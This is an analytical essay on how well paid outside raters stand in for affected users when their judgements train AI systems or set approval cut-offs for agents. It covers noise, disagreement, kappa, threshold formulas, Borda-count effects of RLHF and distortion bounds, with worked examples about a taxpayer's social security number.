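# Human raters as stand-ins for users' own preferences in AI oversight

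## Who judges, for whom, and what the judgement is used for

Developers of AI systems show people examples of what a system might write or do, ask which are acceptable or which are better, and use the answers to train the system or to build a filter around it. The people who answer are mostly paid contractors or survey participants, and the system will usually serve somebody else. An *outside rater* (or third-party annotator) judges an AI output or action meant for another person, the *affected user*, who bears the consequences. How well the rater can stand in for the user matters more now that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with tools such as email and payment services, act in people's names.

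Suppose a taxpayer tells an agent to file her return. The agent has her social security number in memory, and its next step is to send the number to another company's tax tool. At this point, called an *approval gate*, the agent either goes ahead or stops to ask her. It goes ahead if a score is above a set value, the *cut-off*. The score comes from answers that strangers gave about similar requests.

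The case is close to one in a real design. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an assistant that answers such requests for the user. One line of its sample input lists a query about last year's tax filing, a tax management tool, the social security number and the recommendation "Deny". An algorithm worked out that recommendation from many people's past choices.

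### From a rating to an action

To create items for people to judge, Wu and colleagues had a language model write queries that someone might put to an agent, then removed the redundant ones by hand, leaving 65 queries covering 21 tools. They recruited 205 US adults on Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share". These answers are technically *first-party labels*, judgements by the person concerned, though the errand is invented. When a developer applies them to the taxpayer, they become a stranger's judgement.

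Next, someone has to combine several people's answers into a single *pooled label*, by majority vote or averaging. The result depends heavily on which answers are counted. For the data that the tax tool needed, 22.6% of answers were "always", 50.2% were yes for this once, 9.2% were no for this once and 18.0% were "never". Counting both kinds of yes gives 72.8% approval. Counting only "always" and "never", as Wu and colleagues did for their training data, gives about 56%. But the gate has to decide whether the agent may act *without asking*, and only the "always" answers, 22.6% of the total, gave that permission.

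Those figures also combine all the data the tax tool needed. Participants withheld the social security number in about 46.3% of the cases where a task required it, which leaves a yes share of roughly 54%. Suppose a developer used the share of yes answers as the score and set the cut-off at 70%. The agent would send the social security number if the answers were scored by tool, but would stop and ask if the same answers were scored by type of data.

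No developer can collect ratings on every request in advance, so real systems use a model trained on the pooled labels to give each new request a score or a confidence. The developer picks the cut-off, ideally by weighing the harm of a wrong approval against the nuisance of a needless question. A stricter cut-off lowers *coverage*, the share of cases that the system decides by itself. When Wu and colleagues required a confidence of 0.91, their assistant could decide 25.9% of requests, and the user would have had to handle the rest.

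Developers shape chatbots' behaviour through a similar process. The standard technique is reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. Annotators rank possible outputs, and the developer merges the rankings where several people judged the same output. The developer then trains a *reward model* that can score any output, and adjusts the chatbot so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often. This process has no cut-off at the moment of action, and the raters' preferences affect everything the chatbot does, which makes their influence harder to trace afterwards.

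The last steps of the gate version are already in wide use. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a classifier checks each tool call before it runs, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026). By August, Anthropic had made this the default on four of its plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reads the documentation as suggesting that the classifier is another Claude model. If so, outside raters may influence its decisions only indirectly, through that model's training.

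### What the score is supposed to predict

A score of this kind could aim at what the taxpayer wants approved, what she would click if a prompt appeared, or what is safe. People easily confuse these aims. The documentation that Willison quotes has the classifier decide whether an action "matches what you asked for", which is about the user's wishes. Anthropic's announcement stresses a check for destructive actions such as mass deletion, which is about safety. An action can pass either test and fail the other. For example, the taxpayer may want her number sent to a tool that happens to be fraudulent.

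Users' clicks on permission prompts are weak evidence of what they want. People who face many prompts in a row stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of single permission requests but 39% of plans.

Clicks are also a poor guide to safety. Wu and colleagues included data that the task did not need in a quarter of their permission questions. Participants shared this data about 78% of the time when they wrongly thought it was necessary, and still shared it about 38% of the time when they had correctly marked it as unnecessary. Only 3.0% of participants never shared any unnecessary data. A model trained to predict these answers would learn to approve unnecessary transfers, and doing so would raise its accuracy score.

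The same study contains the opposite mismatch. Wu and colleagues class a refusal to share data a tool needs as "under-permissioning", a departure from the appropriate answer, yet they also assume that some people will refuse because they are uncomfortable sharing it. If the labels are meant to record what the taxpayer wants approved, her refusal to share the number is a correct label, even if the return never gets filed.

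### Why a stranger's answer can be wrong

Even when a rater's judgement is meant to match what the taxpayer wants, the rater may say "yes, share it" when the taxpayer would not want it shared. How to correct this error depends on its cause.

*Label noise* is error in a recorded answer that the same rater would not repeat if asked again and answering carefully. For example, a rater might misread the request or click the wrong button near the end of a long session. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, attribute noise to lapses of attention, unclear guidelines and plain mistakes, and they recommend short tasks, practice rounds and pilot studies to reduce it. Extra raters also help, since independent errors tend to cancel out, but they don't help when a badly worded question misleads everyone in the same direction.

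*Disagreement* is a difference between people that remains when each of them answers carefully and consistently. For example, some people never give software their social security number, while others don't mind. In Wu and colleagues' data, the number was among the ten types of data on which participants differed most, and they agreed most about music listening history. Kraus and Kroll argue that how to treat differing answers depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one correct answer, so a dissenting count is noise. Annotators identifying sexist or political language rely on their own beliefs and experience, so the spread of their answers is information that a majority vote discards. Hiring more raters measures the split more precisely, but it can't show which side a particular user is on.

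The *perspective gap* is the part of an outside rater's error that comes from not knowing the user's aims, circumstances or values. If a thief used the taxpayer's number last year, or her accountant has already filed, many careful raters who don't know this can agree unanimously and still be wrong about her. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem in the training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. The team told labelers to infer what the writer of each prompt had intended, but acknowledged that the guess might differ from the real intention. For a while the team also had labelers mark outputs as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how the outputs would be used.

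Researchers cannot tell from a single recorded answer whether it reflects noise, disagreement between raters, or a gap between the rater's perspective and the affected user's. To detect noise, they have to ask the same rater the same question again. They can identify disagreement only by comparing raters who each answer consistently, and they can find the perspective gap only if someone asks the affected user.

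### Kappa

Most annotation projects do none of this and report how far the raters agreed with one another. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who answer at random will coincide some of the time. *Kappa* corrects for that:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For example, the two "raters" in Kraus and Kroll's paper are classifiers meant to keep controversial questions away from a workplace chatbot, and both judged the same 7,795 questions.

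| | Model 2 flags | Model 2 passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model 1 flags** | 64 | 23 | 87 |
| **Model 1 passes** | 988 | 6,720 | 7,708 |
| **Total** | 1,052 | 6,743 | 7,795 |

The classifiers agree on 64 + 6,720 questions, or 87.03%, which is only slightly more than chance would produce. Model 1 passes 98.9% of questions and Model 2 passes 86.5%, so if their verdicts were independent, both would pass the same question 85.54% of the time (0.989 × 0.865, computed before rounding) and both would flag it 0.15% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 85.69%, and kappa is (87.03 − 85.69) / (100 − 85.69), or about 0.094. A program that passed every question would agree with Model 1 on 98.9% of them but have a kappa of 0.

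Kappa doesn't distinguish noise from disagreement, and it compares raters only with each other. Two strangers who both approve the taxpayer's number every time agree perfectly, whatever she thinks. High agreement can even be a sign of a problem. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project on television violence whose coders, after much training to agree, put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as a crime show.

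Kraus and Kroll's own remedy is to draw raters from the feature's actual users. To choose between the two classifiers, they recruited 86 people who matched those users in education, language and country, and drew the questions from a sample of 50 that Model 2 had flagged and Model 1 had passed. Six people failed an attention check, leaving 80. Agreement was low, at 0.21 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa for larger groups in which each person sees only some of the items. Most answers leaned towards "yes, this calls for a subjective or value-based response", and Kraus and Kroll concluded that the stricter Model 2 better fitted users' preferences. This conclusion seems shaky. The participants were the right people to ask, but Kraus and Kroll asked them whether a question calls for an opinion, not whether they would want the chatbot to refuse it.

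### What makes a rater a good proxy

Coyne argues that developers seldom decide what their raters are for. On the *extension* model, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, and the designers may overrule them at will. On the *evidence* model, raters provide independent evidence about a fact or about what a community prefers. On the *authority* model, the raters' verdict counts because of who they are, and Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature. A lone annotator lacks this authority because it requires a random or representative group and a developer who has agreed to be bound by that group.

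"A good proxy" changes its meaning with the role. Put to the tax case, Coyne's distinctions come out roughly like this:

| Role of the rater | Question to ask about the number | A good proxy is someone who | Is high agreement a good sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Does company policy let the agent send it? | answers as the designers would | Yes |
| Evidence about a fact | Does the tool need it to file the return? | knows about tax software | Yes |
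| Evidence about preferences | Would most users let the agent send it? | belongs to a representative sample, or reads the public well | Not necessarily |
| Authority | Should agents be allowed to send it unasked? | sits on a fairly drawn panel | Not necessarily |

Dropping a rater for dissent makes sense when the rater's role is extension but defeats the purpose when it is authority, so Coyne calls a mixture of the two flatly inconsistent. A company may also be tempted to claim that its raters have one role while using them in another. It might say that representative members of the public approved a default when its raters were in fact following the company's guidelines. Coyne worries that responsibility for any harm then seems to shift away from the developer, who has kept control all along.

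The table does not include the taxpayer herself. A stranger's judgement could in principle be evidence of whether she minds, but the relevant qualification would be knowing her, which no method of selecting raters provides. Coyne is writing about how a model should behave towards everyone, where this gap between raters and the individual matters less. Coyne's main recommendation, to split a judgement into parts and collect each part from suitable people, still applies well here. Outsiders can judge whether the tool needs the number, and a survey can estimate how many people object, but neither can establish whether she does.

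### InstructGPT

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open in stating that they had aligned their model to the preferences of about 40 contracted labelers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They added that they were also aligning it to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and ruled on edge cases in a shared chat room. Coyne cites this influence in classing the project as extension. That label fits the hiring process, which used a soft cut-off of 75% agreement with the researchers, but it fits less well with the instruction to infer what the user had intended, which treats labelers' judgements as evidence about the user.

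The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% (±1.5) of the time. A separate group, hired without the screening test and kept out of the training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not produce higher agreement. Both figures are raw percentages. If each comparison is treated as an even choice between two outputs, 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.45. Most comparisons had only one labeler, to save money, so any noise or personal taste in that person's judgements passed into the reward model with no other labels to average it out.

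Reward models trained on the choices of some contract labelers predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. This is decent evidence that one labeler can stand in for another, but little evidence that labelers can stand in for the customers who wrote the prompts, because the main measure of success was again how often labelers preferred the new model's outputs. If the labelers all misread a customer's purpose in the same way, they would have rated the model higher for making the same mistake.

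## What theory says about noise, disagreement and cut-offs

At an approval gate an agent can act or ask, and either choice can cost the user something. If it sends the taxpayer's social security number when she would have refused, she suffers a loss L. If it stops to ask, she pays a smaller cost A for the interruption. Let p be the probability that she approves. Acting costs her (1 − p) × L on average, since the loss arises only when she disapproves, and asking costs A whatever her answer. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than A, which gives the rule:

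act without asking only if p > 1 − A/L

If an unwanted disclosure is ten times as bad as an interruption (L = 10, A = 1), the cut-off is 0.9. When p is 0.95, acting causes an average harm of 0.5, compared with 1 for asking. When p is 0.8, the average harm from acting rises to 2, so the agent should stop and ask. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so a developer who thinks the disclosure is a hundred times as bad as an interruption should use a cut-off of 0.99.

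The rule depends on users answering accurately when asked, and approval fatigue makes that doubtful. If a tired user clicks "yes" to half the things she doesn't want, asking prevents only half the loss, so L/2 replaces L in the formula and the cut-off drops to 0.8. By this calculation, inattentive users are a reason to ask less often, though they are also a reason to design better prompts.

The harder problem is estimating p, the probability that this particular taxpayer approves. Nobody knows p, so a developer estimates it from q, the share of other people who approve. The two are equal if the developer knows nothing about her except that she comes from the same population as those people.

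### Noise moves the cut-off

Suppose the raters do come from that population, but each recorded answer has a probability e of being the wrong way round. The approvals in the data are then a mixture of real approvals and misrecorded refusals:

observed score = (1 − e) × p + e × (1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e) × p

With e = 0.1, a true approval rate of 0.9 appears in the data as 0.82, so 0.82 is the correct cut-off for observed scores. Unanimous approval appears as only 0.9. If a developer ignores the noise and keeps the cut-off at 0.9, the agent acts only when approval is unanimous and asks about everything else. At e = 0.2, no observed score can exceed 0.8, so the agent never acts.

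Random flips pull every score towards one half, so with a high cut-off they make an agent too cautious, which is a nuisance but fairly safe. Errors that lean towards approval are more dangerous, and raters might make them when they work through a long batch of requests without paying much attention. If half of all refusals are recorded as approvals, while real approvals are recorded correctly, a case with a true approval rate of p gets an observed score of 0.5 + 0.5p. The same cut-off of 0.9 then admits cases with p = 0.8, where one user in five objects and the expected loss from acting is twice that from asking. The correct cut-off for the observed score would be 0.95.

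| True share approving | Observed, if 10% of answers flip at random | Observed, if half of refusals become approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 95% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% |

Both cases follow from one formula. If p is the true share of approvals, a the share of approvals recorded as refusals, and b the share of refusals recorded as approvals, the observed score is b + (1 − a − b) × p. Someone who knows both a and b can solve for p. Knowing only that raters are "90% accurate" isn't enough, because whether the cut-off should go down or up depends on the direction of the errors.

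All this also treats the score as an exact percentage, as if the developer had unlimited answers per item. If 80% of people approve of an action, five raters will all approve it about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33), even if nobody makes a mistake. It also assumes that there is no perspective gap. If 95% of careful outsiders approve of something that only 70% of users want, correcting for raters' mistakes won't close that gap.

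The most important assumption, though, is that error rates do not vary by item. Suppose half of the items are easy, with no errors, and half are confusing, with 20% of answers flipped. The average error rate is 10%, so the developer applies the corrected cut-off of 0.82 to every item. The agent then acts on easy items when only 82% of users approve, which is too lax, and never acts on confusing items, because their scores cannot exceed 0.8. The right cut-offs were 0.9 for easy items and 0.74 for confusing ones, and the developer could not have worked out either from the average error rate.

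Some evidence suggests that the quality of a score depends on the item. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each output in 150 pairs of model outputs. A popular reward model's predictions differed from these estimates by an average of 16 percentage points when the prompt had one correct answer and 26 points when it had several. Retraining the reward model with a language model's simulated judgements, used to estimate how far people would disagree, reduced the larger error to 23 points. The study is small, and it measures error against three outsiders' guesses about ten hypothetical people. Still, errors of this size would swamp the eight-point correction derived above.

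### What more raters can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable answers is to collect more and take the majority. Suppose 60% of users approve an action, 40% refuse it, and every rater answers carefully.

| Number of raters | Chance that the majority approves | Chance that the pooled label matches a randomly chosen user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 65% | 53% |
| 5 | 68% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 60% |

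The middle column shows that with 101 raters, the label hardly ever changes if the developer repeats the exercise with new people. But the label is still wrong for the 40% of users who refuse. Adding a hundred raters to the first improves the match with an individual user by only eight points, and even unlimited raters can't raise it above 60%.

The first two columns would be the same if every user approved but the question was so confusing that each rater answered wrongly 40% of the time. In that case, though, the majority of 101 raters would be right for every user 98% of the time. Adding raters reduces the errors caused by noise, but it doesn't resolve disagreement among users.

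Taking a majority vote among more raters corrects for noise only if errors don't favour one side too strongly. If only 40% of users approve of an action, but half of the refusals are wrongly recorded as approvals, the observed approval rate is 70%. A majority of five raters then approves the action 84% of the time, and a majority of 101 does so almost always, even though most users disapprove.

### The ceiling for rules that treat everyone alike

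Any rule that ignores who the user is must give the same verdict to everybody. On an item that a share q of users approve, "approve" is right for q of them and "refuse" for 1 − q, so the best possible verdict is right for the larger of the two. Averaged over items, this gives the ceiling:

highest possible accuracy = average of max(q, 1 − q)

For three items with approval rates of 95%, 60% and 30%, the ceiling is the average of 95%, 60% and 70%, or 75%. A predictor that scores 75% on these items has done as well as anyone could without information about individuals. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A score of 75% could reflect bad raters, a bad model, or a perfect model of people who disagree.

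Randomising doesn't help when users want different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give an extreme example with two equally common types of user and two responses, where each type gets a benefit of 1 from its favourite and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same response yields an average benefit of one half, and so does any lottery over the two. A policy that can see each user's type yields 1, because it can give every user their favourite.

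Partial information about users raises the ceiling part of the way. If the item with 60% approval has 90% approval in one half of the population and 30% in the other, a rule that uses each user's half can be right 80% of the time on that item. The ceiling rises only if group membership helps predict users' answers. If the same people are split by a trait unrelated to their views, approval is 60% in both groups and the ceiling doesn't change.

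An agent that can ask can exceed the ceiling, because the user's answer gives it information about her, but each question interrupts her. With L = 10 and A = 1, the best uniform gate acts on the item with 95% approval, for an average loss of 0.5, and asks about the other two, for a loss of 1 each. An agent that knew every user's wishes would incur no loss on any of the three items.

### When users agree about the action but not about the stakes

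The cut-off depends on L, which varies between people. Suppose two users are each 93% likely to approve a disclosure. For one of them, an unwanted disclosure is ten times as bad as a prompt, so her cut-off is 0.9 and the agent should act. For the other, it is fifty times as bad, so her cut-off is 0.98 and the agent should ask. No single action suits both users, however accurately the agent estimates p. How bad a prompt is also varies. For someone who is driving, it might be three times as bad as usual, which would lower a cut-off of 0.9 to 0.7.

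A developer who must use a single cut-off can base it on the average L of all users only if those who would refuse have a typical L, because only they suffer the loss. Suppose 95% of users approve sending a social security number. If the other 5% would each lose 10, acting causes an average loss of 0.5 per user and is better than asking. If the 5% are mostly past victims of identity theft who would each lose 40, the average loss is 2 and asking is better. Raters' yes and no answers would be the same in both cases, because a vote doesn't record how much the voter stands to lose.

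### Hidden context and the Borda count

Comparisons between outputs, the raw material of RLHF, have the same blind spot. The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers option x to option y depends on the difference between their scores:

P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of y − score of x))

When two responses have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to choose either, and when the gap is large, the rater will almost certainly choose the one with the higher score. Training a reward model means finding the scores that best fit all the raters' choices, as though one person with slightly inconsistent judgement had made them all.

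Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what this procedure produces when the choices really come from different people. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but isn't an input to the reward model. The term covers both noise and disagreement. It includes lapses of attention, a rater's identity if the developer pools the data anonymously, and the instruction a rater was following if some raters were judging helpfulness and others harmlessness.

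Their main theorem is that, given unlimited data and an even spread of comparisons, the fitted scores rank the options by *Borda count*. This voting rule ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average, counting every preference as one win regardless of its strength.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with three equally common types of user who rate short, medium and long summaries. One type strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium. The bottom row of the table assumes that people always choose the option they rate higher and toss a coin when they are indifferent.

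| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A's rating | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B's rating | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C's rating | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average rating | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate (Borda) | 42% | 67% | 42% |

Medium has the lowest average rating and the highest Borda count. Types A and B each rank it second, which is enough for it to win two out of three comparisons, and the data don't record their strong feelings about the alternatives. Shirali and colleagues assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Under that assumption, medium still wins, but with only about 50.3% of its comparisons. The size of the problem therefore depends on how consistently people choose.

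The harm can fall on the people with the most at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on pooled feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms students who need the money.

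Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count can rank options differently from their average ratings even when a majority agrees with those ratings on every pair. Suppose three people rate options x, y and z at 10, 1 and 0, while two others rate them at 0, 2 and 1. Option x has the highest average rating, then y, then z, and a majority agrees with that order in each comparison. But the Borda count ranks y first, because all five people prefer y to z, so y wins 70% of its comparisons and x only 60%.

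Borda counts also depend on which comparisons the developer collects. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two options are nearly tied, and a third, weaker one makes up 2% of the options that raters see. Raising its share to 4% reverses the order of the two leaders, even with unlimited data and no change in anyone's preferences. This happens because one leader beats the third option more often than the other leader does, so it gains more when that option appears more often.

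They found a similar reversal in a Pew Research Center survey of 5,101 people about buying an electric car. With uniform sampling, the third of four answers came first by Borda count, though no political group ranked it first. A modest change in the sampling moved another answer into first place. The example illustrates the reversal more than it measures it, because they selected the question and had to infer the strength of people's preferences from a model.

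Pooling does no damage under some conditions. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned order matches the order of average utility if the hidden variation is independent across options, has the same distribution for each and is reasonably well behaved. This resembles the requirement that error rates not vary by item. A rater's random misjudgements may well meet these conditions. Real differences between people usually won't, because someone who dislikes sharing financial data will dislike it in each option that involves it.

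Outside those conditions, comparisons alone can't identify average utility, however many a developer collects. Two populations can give identical answers even if the dissenters would lose a little in one and a great deal in the other. Average utility may not always be the better target, though. Siththaranjan and colleagues concede that catering to whoever holds the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count is also open to manipulation, since raters can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

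They propose having the reward model output a spread of possible scores for each response. They tested this on a dataset where raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25.1% of a set of jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. One version of the new model, which scored each response by the low end of its spread, did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

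An approval gate could use the same method and ask for approval whenever the spread is wide. Noise can produce a wide spread as easily as disagreement can, so a developer can use the spread to find cases to examine, but not to determine which of the two caused it.

### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss as *distortion*, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a training method delivers, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get half of what they could have had. They assume that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry rule with a common parameter β, which sets how reliably people pick what they prefer. At β = 5, a person picks the better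 of two options 99.3% of the time when their utilities differ by 1, the maximum, and 62% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 and 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof uses a small minority with strong preferences. For example, with β = 5, suppose 19.9% of people value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the remaining 80.1% value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.1. When the special option is compared with any other, the minority almost always votes for it and the majority leans slightly against it, so the votes split 50–50. All other comparisons also split 50–50. The data therefore don't distinguish the special option from the rest, even though its average utility is 0.199 and theirs is 0.080.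 A method that relies on these data can only guess, so with many options it will nearly always miss the special one and achieve about 40% of the highest possible average utility.

Under this formula, distortion grows as people choose more reliably, so some inconsistency is useful. People who barely care answer almost at random, and those who care a lot answer the same way every time, so how often they choose each option gives some information about how strongly they feel. If everyone always picked their favourite, however slight the preference, that information would be lost. Noise would need correcting in a yes-or-no approval score, but here it is the only source of information about intensity.

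This works only if inconsistency reflects weak preference, but it may just reflect carelessness. A rater who has strong preferences but clicks the wrong button 10% of the time will never show more than a 90% preference for anything. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that corresponds to a gap of about 2.2 points between the two scores, whatever the true gap is. Careful raters would in effect have more influence than careless ones with the same preferences.

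Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, and Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion matches the lower bound exactly. Standard RLHF does worse. At β = 5, they guarantee that its distortion is at most 6.4, assuming there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its starting point.

When developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they do in practice, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. This happens because the fitted scores are most accurate for options that appear in many comparisons. If the closeness requirement rules those options out, the model has to choose among options with inaccurate scores.

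These are worst-case results, and the populations constructed to produce them may be rare. An experiment by Brodkey and colleagues gives some idea of the loss in a more ordinary case. They took people's ratings of four coffees, trained on one simulated comparison per person, and used held-out ratings to compare each group's result with the best single choice for that group. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that used people's group membership reduced this to 1.08. Coffee is a very different subject from social security numbers, and the gain depends on people within a group sharing tastes. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that when the information about users is unrelated to their preferences, the original lower bound still applies in full.

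### One policy for people who differ

Shirali and colleagues argue that a developer who must give everyone the same policy should choose it by the average reward across types of user. They start from the premise that a person's choices in comparisons depend only on the differences between their reward scores, so adding ten points to every score of one type would change none of that type's choices. A sensible way of combining people's scores should give the same result after a change that comparisons can't detect.

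Choosing the option that is best for the worst-off type fails this test. If type A scores two options at 1 and 3, and type B scores them at 5 and 4, the lowest scores are 1 for the first option and 3 for the second, so this rule picks the second. Adding ten to both of type A's scores changes no one's choice between the options, but the lowest scores become 5 and 4, so the rule now picks the first. The average is higher for the second option in both cases. Shirali and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of scores pass the test, and treating people equally makes the weighted sum an average.

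The argument shows that the average is well defined, but not that it is fair. It also holds only if a point on type A's scale is worth the same as a point on type B's. A policy that maximises the average can still act against many individual users, as any uniform policy must when people disagree.

Even a developer who accepts the goal cannot reach it with anonymous labels. One proof adds completely indifferent people to a population and scales up everyone else's scores to keep the average the same. As the indifferent group grows, the data approach coin flips, and no algorithm can recover a ranking from those.

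Shirali and colleagues' method can estimate how much raters differ using only pairs of judgements known to come from the same person. Take a question to which 60% of answers are "yes". If each person says yes with probability 0.6, two independent answers from one person will both be yes 36% of the time. If instead 60% of people always say yes and 40% always say no, both answers will be yes 60% of the time. Two answers per person therefore easily distinguish populations that would look identical with one answer each, provided that people aren't just repeating what they remember saying. The method doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice, because a model trained on paired judgements can estimate what the repeated answers would be. It uses its estimate of how much people differ to correct the training objective, which brings the policy closer to the average reward but doesn't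 guarantee that it gets there.

If every type of user labels every item, there is an exact method, but it learns only from items on which all the types agree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any exact method that trains the policy directly on the labels must discard every item with a dissenting answer. If each type independently chose either of two answers with equal probability, that would discard seven items in eight with four types and about 99.8% of them with ten. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which uses all the data but requires more training and storage.

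### Assumptions that need data

The noise formulas can be trusted for a real gate only if error rates are estimated from repeated questions and are either similar across items or known for each type of item. The perspective gap must also be small, which only users' own answers can confirm. Errors that lean towards approval matter more than their number suggests.

How well a uniform rule can do depends on how q varies between items. One rule for everyone loses little if most actions have approval rates near 0 or 100%. If many are near 50%, the developer needs information about the user, and we don't yet know whether anything a system can observe, such as her group or past choices, predicts her answer well enough to clear a cut-off of 0.9. The formula for the cut-off also needs values for L and A, which votes and comparisons don't provide. Users would have to say or show how much they mind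 an unwanted action and how much they mind a prompt. Using a single L for everyone is safe only if the people who refuse don't have unusually large potential losses.

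## Comparisons of outsiders' judgements with the person's own

To measure the perspective gap, researchers have to ask the affected user. In a *paired design*, the user and outside raters label the same item, the raters without seeing her answer, and the researchers count how often the labels match. Her label is the standard, so any mismatch counts as the raters' error. In the tax case, the taxpayer would say whether the agent may send her social security number, and strangers who had read the same request would guess her answer.

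The meaning of a mismatch depends on what the outsiders are asked. If they give their own opinion, a mismatch may be ordinary disagreement, where an outsider minds something that the person doesn't. If they predict the person's answer, a mismatch points to carelessness or to something they didn't know about the person. Prediction is therefore the cleaner test of the perspective gap.

The first-party labels used as the standard can also be wrong. If the taxpayer misreads the request, raters who judged her wishes correctly are marked wrong. The formula for noisy scores applies here too. If 10% of first-party labels are reversed, a rater who is right about users' wishes 90% of the time will match only 82% of the labels. Paired studies therefore make good raters look worse than they are, and the perspective gap accounts for only part of the shortfall from 100%.

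### Emotions in social media posts

The most complete example concerns emotions, which a writer knows and a reader has to infer. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 123 US adults, who uploaded screenshots of 729 posts they had written in the past year. The participants ticked every emotion they believed each of their posts expressed, from a list of 27 emotions plus "neutral".

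Six other people then labelled each post. Three matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these. They saw the same screenshot and list, and were asked to identify the emotions the author had expressed. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did the same task. Li and colleagues pooled the answers by majority vote, separately for matched raters, unmatched raters and models.

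Raw accuracy would be useless here because most of the 28 boxes are empty. On a post with three emotions, a rater who ticked nothing would get 25 boxes out of 28 right. Li and colleagues' main measure, F1, ignores boxes that both sides left empty. It combines *precision*, the share of the rater's ticks that the author also made, with *recall*, the share of the author's ticks that the rater also made:

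F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki and ticked love, excitement and optimism. Suppose a rater ticked love and joy. One of the rater's two ticks is right, so precision is 1/2. The rater found one of the author's three emotions, so recall is 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. F1 ranges from 0 for answers with nothing in common to 1 for identical answers. *Macro* F1 is the average of the scores for each emotion, so a rare emotion such as grief counts as much as joy.

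| | Precision | Recall | Macro F1, 28 categories | Macro F1, 7 broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Unmatched raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Averaged over emotions, even the matched raters missed 71% of the emotions the authors reported, and the authors had not reported 62% of the emotions the raters named. Some of these errors are near misses, such as labelling excitement as joy. Merging the categories into seven broad groups removes most of the near misses but raises the matched raters' score only to 0.47.

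The models' lead comes entirely from recall, since their precision was no better than the matched raters'. The models named more emotions per post and chose "neutral" for only 0.1% of posts, compared with 6.3% for the authors. An approval gate needs precision more than recall, because a wrong approval is usually worse for the user than a needless question. A proxy that finds more of what the user would approve, but is wrong just as often when it approves something, would raise coverage without making the gate safer.

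Majority voting may have lowered the human raters' recall, since the pooled label leaves out any emotion that only one of three people noticed. Individual matched raters had an average recall of 0.39. That figure is averaged over posts instead of emotions, so it isn't strictly comparable with the 0.29 in the table, but the difference is in the direction this explanation predicts.

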